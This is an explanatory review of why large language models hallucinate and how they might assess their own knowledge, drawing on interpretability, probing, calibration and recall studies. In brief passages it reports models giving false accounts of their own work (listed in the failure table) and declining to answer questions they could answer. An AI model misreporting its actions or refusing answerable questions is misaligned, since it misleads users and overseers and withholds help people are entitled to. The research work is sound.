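# The Different Failures Behind AI Hallucination and the Self-Checks Each One Needs

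## What counts as hallucination and how a model can assess itself

Hallucination is the usual name for a false or unsupported statement that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, presents as fact. The word comes from medicine, where it means perceiving something that is not there. The resemblance is loose, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes these "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" from the human perceptual experience.

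"Hallucination" covers failures that have little in common. A model may state something false because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but fails to produce it, because it has lost track of where a claim came from, because a step in its reasoning is wrong, or because it guesses without indicating that it is guessing. A check that catches one of these failures can miss another.

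### From text to answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Whatever the model has already written therefore becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

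The probabilities depend partly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For most of its training, a model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model picks up grammar, facts about the world and some ability to reason from this. Later stages train it to follow instructions and to give responses that people prefer. The knowledge stored in the weights is called the model's parametric memory. The probabilities also depend on the context, which is the text available to the model when it answers: the question, any documents or tool results, and its own earlier output.

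A model uses this same token-by-token procedure whether it is recalling a fact or making one up, and nothing in the procedure marks the difference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must say from memory who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and names Haruki Murakami instead of the winner, Jon Fosse.

### Two older ways to sort the errors

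Liu and colleagues trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation with no connection to the original sentence. Research on automatic summaries then divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, a division that is still standard. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves and mark every passage that the article did not support. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and a program's summary called his likely opponent, Sadiq Khan, a former mayor. The article mentions both Khan and the office, but does not say that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something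 the source does not contain, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. The BBC's own summary of that article included the year of the election, 2016, which counts as an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions it. But the annotators judged more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations erroneous.

People soon began asking models questions without supplying a document, and Huang and colleagues proposed two categories of hallucination that cover this use. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or cannot be verified, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. In one of their examples, a document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but the model's summary places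 it in the mountains. In another, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

Both divisions sort an answer by what it conflicts with and don't explain what caused it. The Edison error is a factuality hallucination whether the model never learned about Alexander Graham Bell, learned about Bell but failed to retrieve the name, learned the mistake from an inaccurate web page, or guessed. A web search would help if the model never learned the fact, while rewording the question may be enough if it did. Huang and colleagues therefore discuss causes in a separate part of their survey.

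Researchers can disagree about whether the same answer is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

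### Whether every error counts

Researchers also disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) reports a broad, formal definition from computability theory, under which a model hallucinates if its output differs from the single correct output for even one input. Read literally, this makes an honest "I don't know" a hallucination whenever an answer exists. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires a visible claim that is false against a stated reference. Their definition covers "X is 70% likely", since someone could show it to be wrong, but not the vaguer "X is likely true".

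*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) use a narrow definition that counts only confident errors, because an open warning gives the reader a reason to check. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt, so they test the text, not the model's inner state. By their count, 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident or plausible error.

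A wrong answer with "I'm not certain" attached counts as a hallucination under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, so the two definitions can give different hallucination rates for the same answers. Under the narrow definition, a model could bring its rate to zero by attaching the same disclaimer to everything. Yona and colleagues prevent this by requiring each hedge to reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. In what follows, hallucination means a false or unsupported statement that a model makes without a matching warning. A blanket disclaimer does not count as a matching warning.

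### Monitoring and control

To give a matching warning, a system must assess itself, which means estimating whether its own answer, or its ability to answer, can be trusted. Psychologists have studied this in humans for decades and call it metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

The feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that they would recognize an answer they cannot recall. An early landmark, *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965), reports two experiments on it with 22 and 16 people. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the procedure. People first tried to recall answers to general questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each answer they could not recall, they predicted whether they would recognize it. Then they took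 a multiple-choice test, where the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The predictions were fairly accurate, so people had some idea of what was in their memory even when they could not recall it. Dozens of later experiments found these judgments reliably better than chance but far from perfect, although lucky guesses on the multiple-choice test make the judgments look somewhat less accurate than they are.

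Hart thought such a signal would save effort. If it indicates that an item is not in memory, a person can stop searching and look the answer up. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares Hart's idea to a computer directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them, and argues that people have no such directory. On Koriat's account, they start trying to remember and judge by how much comes to mind and how easily. Both correct and incorrect fragments can strengthen the feeling of knowing, so when retrieval goes wrong, the feeling does too. Any check that relies on the process it is supposed to check could fail in the same way.

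Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, provide terms for what such a signal does. They separate an object level, where the remembering happens, from a meta level that keeps a model of it. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries information back down to start, continue or stop an activity. In one of their experiments, students could study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. Control worked, since the students stopped when they felt sure, but the monitoring that made them feel sure was wrong.

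For a language model, monitoring would be estimating whether an answer is unreliable, and control would be what the system does in response, whether that is searching, trying again, hedging, or abstaining (declining to answer). A system can fail at either, and even a good estimate doesn't help the reader if the system doesn't act on it.

These terms name functions, so a model that declines a question does what a person with a weak feeling of knowing might do, but not necessarily by the same mechanism. Kim and colleagues also borrow psychological terms, but they say that language models work by fundamentally different mechanisms. Nelson and Narens treat even people's reports about the inner workings of their memory as readings from an imperfect instrument, to be compared with performance, and a model's claim to be sure deserves at least as much caution.

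### Four places to look for a signal

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is or look for hedges in its answer. But the model writes its statement of confidence the same way it writes everything else, and it may write "certainly" because confident prose is common in its training text.

A more internal check uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If they are low, the answer may be doubtful. But they can also be low when the model strongly favors one answer, because it splits the probability between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer alongside alternatives and measures the probability it gives to the word "True".

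A consistency check instead measures agreement between repeated answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) typically have the model answer a question ten times. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version, the spread is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, however different their wording, and an even split between two meanings gives about 0.69. The grouping can be wrong. When some answers gave the launch of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

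The last place is the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers record these for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. This requires access to the model's internals and assumes that new questions resemble those in the probe's training set.

### How good is a signal?

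Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right. A method that assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, since 60% are right, but it doesn't help find the two errors. Yona and colleagues use the same constant score to make this point.

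Now suppose another method assigns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the right answers, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, and the right answer scores higher in all but one, 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is the level expected from random scoring and 1.0 is perfect separation. The constant score ties on all six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Halving all the scores of the better method leaves its AUROC at 0.83 but makes it poorly calibrated, because average confidence drops to 0.3 while 60% of the answers are still right.

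Farquhar and colleagues compared several signals over 30 combinations of tasks and models. Agreement in meaning reached an average AUROC of 0.79, P(True) reached 0.70, and plain token probabilities and a probe each reached 0.69. The models were small by today's standards, and P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the ranking may not hold for current systems. Kim and colleagues found that the best signal depends on the type of error: verbal signals for answers that openly express doubt, agreement for errors that a rewording can fix, and activations for errors that no rewording fixes.

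Yona and colleagues put most published AUROC values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model using a well-calibrated score at the low end of this range (0.71) had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### A word with two meanings

Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", but they define it differently, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighboring one. Kim and colleagues use it for cases where a model is confidently wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. They would call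 the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" instead, because the model sometimes answers correctly. Farquhar and colleagues exclude a common misconception that a model repeats every time, while Kim and colleagues would include it. The two definitions overlap only when a model's answer keeps changing and is never right.

It is safer to name the failure itself. The table pairs each one with the question that a self-check would have to answer.

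| Failure | What happens | Question for the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The fact is not in parametric memory | Do I have this fact? |
| Unretrieved fact | The fact is in parametric memory, but the model does not produce it | Could I still find it if I kept trying? |
| Misapplied knowledge | The model gets the question wrong here and right under another wording or setting | Would I give the same answer if the question came in other words? |
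| No available answer | The question concerns something invented, too recent or absent from the supplied text | Is there anything here to know? |
| Lost source | The model confuses what it read, remembered and inferred | Where did I get it? |
| Broken reasoning | A conclusion does not follow from the steps before it | Does this follow? |
| False account of its own work | The model reports a method or an action that did not take place | Did I do what I say I did? |
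| Unmarked guess | The model is unsure, and its wording does not show it | How sure am I, and have I said so? |
| Stored falsehood | Parametric memory holds a false belief, which the model repeats with confidence | What outside my own memory could show that this is wrong? |

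## Missing facts: how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows a name

A language model can write a fluent answer about a fact it never learned, because writing only requires a plausible next word. The best time to catch this is before the model answers, by checking whether its weights store enough information to answer the question. A system that could do this reliably could search or decline instead of guessing.

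The most detailed account of how a model might decide whether it knows a name comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper traces the internal steps behind individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of its case studies examines what Haiku does with an unfamiliar name.

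### Features and interventions

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a "replacement model" that approximates the neurons' combined effect with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. If those texts are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

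For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers run Haiku, force a group of features up or down, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph has an intermediate step through Texas features. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is evidence that Haiku uses the Texas features to reach its answer, which their activity alone would not have shown.

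### A default tendency to decline

Michael Batkin is an invented name. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, Haiku wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable prediction because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, however, Haiku apologized and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. Later training teaches the model to respond this way, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the features responsible.

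Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant says it lacks information or disputes the premise of a question. The chat format alone activates them, so the tendency to decline is present whatever the user asks. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens that tendency. These also seem to be on by default, because a general feature for first names activates them. When Haiku is asked which sport Batkin plays, the word "sport" pushes it toward naming one, but the tendency to decline is stronger.

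When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball". On this account, Haiku declines unless something signals that it has the answer, so it does not have to detect that a fact is missing.

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, which called for a one-word answer, Haiku sometimes replied "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and concluded they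 had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same circuit can produce a hallucination. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, and none of the "known answer" features were active. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

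On the Karpathy question, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, Haiku declined to answer. They infer that the familiar name had switched off Haiku's tendency to decline even though it didn't know the answer. Haiku then made a plausible guess, a well-known paper in the right field.

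Haiku can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the researchers do not know whether the model has any deeper awareness of what it knows or just makes a plausible guess based on the name.

The researchers also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are a biased sample because they are all successes. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Karpathy example shows that a hallucination can arise this way in one model, but not how many hallucinations do.

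### Earlier experiments on known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in smaller models with public weights: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

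x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction. Most of the a's are zero. To intervene, or "steer", the researchers add a multiple of one direction to x while the model runs.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, because a model can correctly guess a fact it doesn't know or fail to produce one it does. They scored each direction by taking the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse.

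The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. In the smallest model, one direction was active for altered names such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while another was active for the real names.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering the chat version of the smallest model with the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time. Steering with the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often than it did without steering. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to the "unknown" direction, it declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

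The autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline to answer, so the later training probably reused an existing ability to recognize names. The "unknown" direction also affects recall. Some parts of the model copy facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer begins. Adding the "unknown" direction made these parts attend less to the name, even when the name was known, so the signal can interfere with retrieval as well as monitor it.

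Haiku's circuit may not work the same way in other models. An informal replication on the base version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, activated features specific to Jordan and raised the probability that Batkin plays basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%, making basketball the model's top answer. But suppressing those features on the Jordan question hurt the correct answer about as much as suppressing the same number of random features, so the test did not isolate a circuit.

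### Familiarity as a stand-in for knowledge

The Karpathy example is a single case. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared familiarity and accuracy more systematically in four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models who 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones were. A probe of the activations before the first word of the answer separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model.

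Yet the largest model described only 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the smallest described none that consistently. The grading was harsh and could mark an answer wrong for being cut off, but even under a more lenient rubric the counts were only 33 and 6. Small models typically identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Although the four models had a nearly perfect signal for unfamiliar names, they declined to answer only twice across 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes.

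Asking a model how well it knows a name may not help either. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a test in which models chose which of two names they recognized better. A model's choices had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely known a name was among all the models tested, but about zero with the model's own record on the names it knew.

A model can also make the opposite error and decline to answer when it knows the fact. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-12B declined to describe 24% of a set of well-known athletes. Steering it toward "unfamiliar" raised this to 100%. Steering it toward "familiar" cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. The experiment used one model and 42 names per group, and the same names were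 used to find the steering direction and to test it. Brzezinka also does not report how many of the 24% the model could have described correctly, so some of those refusals may have been justified.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, describes a clearer case. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally gives the square root of 27 as 3√3. When told that it is a preschool student, it replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. The role strengthens the model's "I don't know" features, even though it can produce the answer.

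Familiarity with a name is a proxy for holding the fact and can fail in both directions, but it is still useful when names range from obscure to famous. In Brzezinka's second study, a familiarity probe predicted wrong answers about real people and places with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.91 in three models that never declined to answer. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers gave 0.78 to 0.81, and the differences between the two methods within each model were too small to be conclusive. But the probe needs only one pass through the model and gives its result before the model writes anything, when the system can still decide to search. An unfamiliar name is a good reason to search, while a familiar one is much weaker evidence that the model has the particular fact.

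### When the knowledge changes

Developers often train a model further to update its knowledge, which could leave its self-assessment out of date. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this. Before the model answers a question, they ask it whether it can answer correctly and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no":

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

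If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, J is 0.75. The AUROC of J then shows how good the judgment is.

To find where in the model this judgment forms, Fu and colleagues corrupted the model's representation of a question's subject. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and checked whether the yes-or-no judgment recovered. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research with the same method had located factual recall about one-third of the way through. This is consistent with the judgment drawing on the results of recall, although Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and the type of intervention.

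Next they trained seven models on trivia questions and answers, and tested them on other trivia questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of J fell in six.

| Model | Accuracy before | AUROC before | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in AUROC | Change in AUROC if judgment training follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 0.519 | +2 | −0.016 | +0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.529 | +6 | −0.035 | +0.248 |
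| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 0.739 | +12 | −0.220 | +0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 0.724 | +7 | −0.042 | +0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 0.762 | +6 | +0.004 | +0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0.819 | +4 | −0.026 | +0.020 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 0.672 | +2 | −0.038 | +0.063 |

All changes are relative to the original model. Qwen2.5-3B dropped by 0.220, which left it barely above chance. The other five drops were much smaller, from 0.016 to 0.042, and the two smallest models were close to chance from the start. The size of the effect also depends on how the training is done. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 0.143 instead of 0.042.

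The damage was clearer on the questions used for training. In the study's main experiment, standard training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87%, while the AUROC of J fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than chance. This training was crude, since it also cut accuracy on other questions from 67% to 55%. But self-judgment also got somewhat worse after a more targeted edit that wrote 200 facts directly into a model's weights. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

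Even before any update, the models' self-assessments erred in both directions. If J above 0.5 counts as a "yes, I can answer", Qwen2.5-3B's self-assessment was "no" for 68% of the questions it got right, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's was "yes" for 81% of the questions it got wrong.

### Training the judgment along with the facts

The table's last column shows that training the judgment after the update repairs the damage. Fu and colleagues' full three-stage method also trains the judgment to follow the model's knowledge as it changes.

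First, the researchers teach the model the facts by correcting its own answers. Suppose it writes that *Pride and Prejudice* was written by Charlotte Brontë. They replace only the name with "Jane Austen" and train only on the replacement, so the rest of the model changes less. During training, they save copies of the model, each of which has learned a different set of facts.

The second stage trains a separate set of added weights to make the judgment. The researchers test every saved copy on every question, and the target is "yes" if the copy answers correctly and "no" if it doesn't. An early copy may get the Austen question wrong and a later one may get it right, so the correct judgment for the same question can change from "no" to "yes". Memorizing one judgment per question therefore doesn't work, and the added weights have to detect what each copy knows.

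In the last stage, the model learns to write brief reasoning, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. When it can answer a question, it earns 2 points for a correct answer and loses 1 for declining. When it can't, it earns 0.5 points for a valid explanation and loses 2 for a wrong answer.

The table below shows Qwen2.5-7B's results at each stage on 1,000 questions not used in training. "False yes" is the share of wrongly answered questions that the model had judged it could answer.

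| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC of J | False yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% |
| After learning the facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% |
| After training the judgment | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% |
| After training the whole response | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% |

Most of the improvement in AUROC came from the second stage. The final model was much better at identifying which questions it could answer, but it still output "yes" for 43% of the questions it got wrong.

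The judgment also needs retraining after each update. Fu and colleagues taught the model three successive batches of facts. When they trained the judgment only after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 and its false "yes" rate rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained it after each batch, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 and the false "yes" rate fell to about 20%.

The method did not help everywhere. Repeating the full procedure on a second set of questions gave an AUROC of 0.647, against 0.629 for the original model. In two older Llama 2 models, training on judgments left the AUROC at exactly 0.5, even though the models learned new answers. For a model whose knowledge has not changed, EliCal, an existing way of training confidence, reached 0.810 without the new method, although it lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The case for the new method is therefore strongest when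 a model's knowledge keeps changing.

### What raises the score

Even the trained judgment depends on cues other than the fact itself. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 on questions where the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 where the model kept giving nearly the same wrong answer. J may therefore be least reliable for a stored falsehood, because a model repeats it consistently.

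J also depends on the text around the question. The researchers placed short passages before 1,460 questions, leaving out any passage that contained the correct answer. With no added text, J averaged 0.60. A few unrelated words lowered it to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. Related but incorrect sentences raised it to 0.77, while accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.7%. Koriat described a similar effect in people, whose feeling of knowing grows as more comes to mind, whether or not it is correct.

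When a system searches before it answers, a passage that is on topic but wrong may make the model more confident without making it more accurate. It is therefore safer to check whether the model knows enough to answer from memory before adding the search results to the context. The passage needs a separate check.

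## Stored facts the model cannot retrieve: the WikiProfile and first-letter experiments

A model can answer wrongly because it fails to retrieve a fact stored in its weights. In that case, the system can keep trying to recall the fact before it searches or declines to answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares a fact missing from the model to an empty shelf, and a stored fact the model fails to retrieve to a lost key. One example question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer "Oasis" may never have learned the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail to name the band when the question mentions only the club. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish between these failures.

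### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

To tell the two apart, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact has ten questions: two test whether the model has stored it, four test whether the model can recall it, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. The researchers tested 13 models and collected eight answers per question. They ran every model with and without reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering.

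Another model graded the answers. If c answers to a question are correct and i are incorrect, the score is

g = c / (c + i)

and the model passes if g is above 0.5. Five correct answers and three incorrect ones give 0.625, which is a pass.

A fact is "encoded" if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions. Both show it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model has to continue the passage in one case and answer a question about the missing name in the other. It does both without reasoning, so that it has less chance to work the answer out.

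A fact is "known" if the model passes all four recall questions without seeing the passage. Two give the band and ask for Paterson, and the other two do the reverse. Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.

These definitions produce five profiles. The table shows the share of facts with each profile in four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
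|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% of the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8%. With reasoning, these shares fell to 12.2% and 10.9%. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

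Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look wide, because a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but cannot count as "known" after one failure. In the larger models, only about 15–30% of the facts not known without reasoning failed in both directions. The models could answer the rest in one direction but not the other. Many of these recall failures are therefore close to misapplied knowledge, where a model gets a question wrong but can answer it in another form.

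Wikipedia is also an easy test, because developers are likely to include it in their training data and the opening paragraph of a page usually covers its best-known facts. It is hard to generalize from the 95–98% figure to specialist manuals, local news or the publications of a minor researcher. A strong model might also infer some answers from the passage instead of remembering them. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed easy to guess, and the smallest model reproduced only 14% of the rest. This suggests that the passages do not simply give the answers away, although a larger model can infer more from the same clues.

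### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used page views to compare rare facts with popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't encode the fact than it seems, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page.

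The direction of the question matters too. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In their experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model learned sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

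How a model is trained explains part of this. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on one reversal test, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

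In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reversed questions for 74%. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have more trouble producing the answer when the question is reversed.

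That is plausible for real bands and clubs, which probably appear in training data in both orders. It does not explain the invented celebrities, because the model was trained on each of them in only one order and may never have formed the reverse link. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the other options.

### Why reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question requires no logical steps, such as which club Oasis first played in. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and found two causes for this effect.

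One is extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, although the filler contained no information. A single "Let me think." helped less. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and on these questions, more than about 2,000 tokens of it made the results worse.

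The other cause is that related facts act as cues. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, except the one that revealed the answer. It still named Birendra. When they replaced those facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

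The model writes these cues itself, so they can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every fact in its own reasoning, this time with web search. On one set of questions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the facts were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap is because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose facts all passed the check would have raised accuracy on the 1,000 difficult questions from 27.9% to 31.3%.

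*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better. Calderon and colleagues found that prompting the larger Gemma 3 models, which lack such training, to think step by step made them more likely to get a question right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to get it right consistently.

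### Twenty-one failed attempts and one letter

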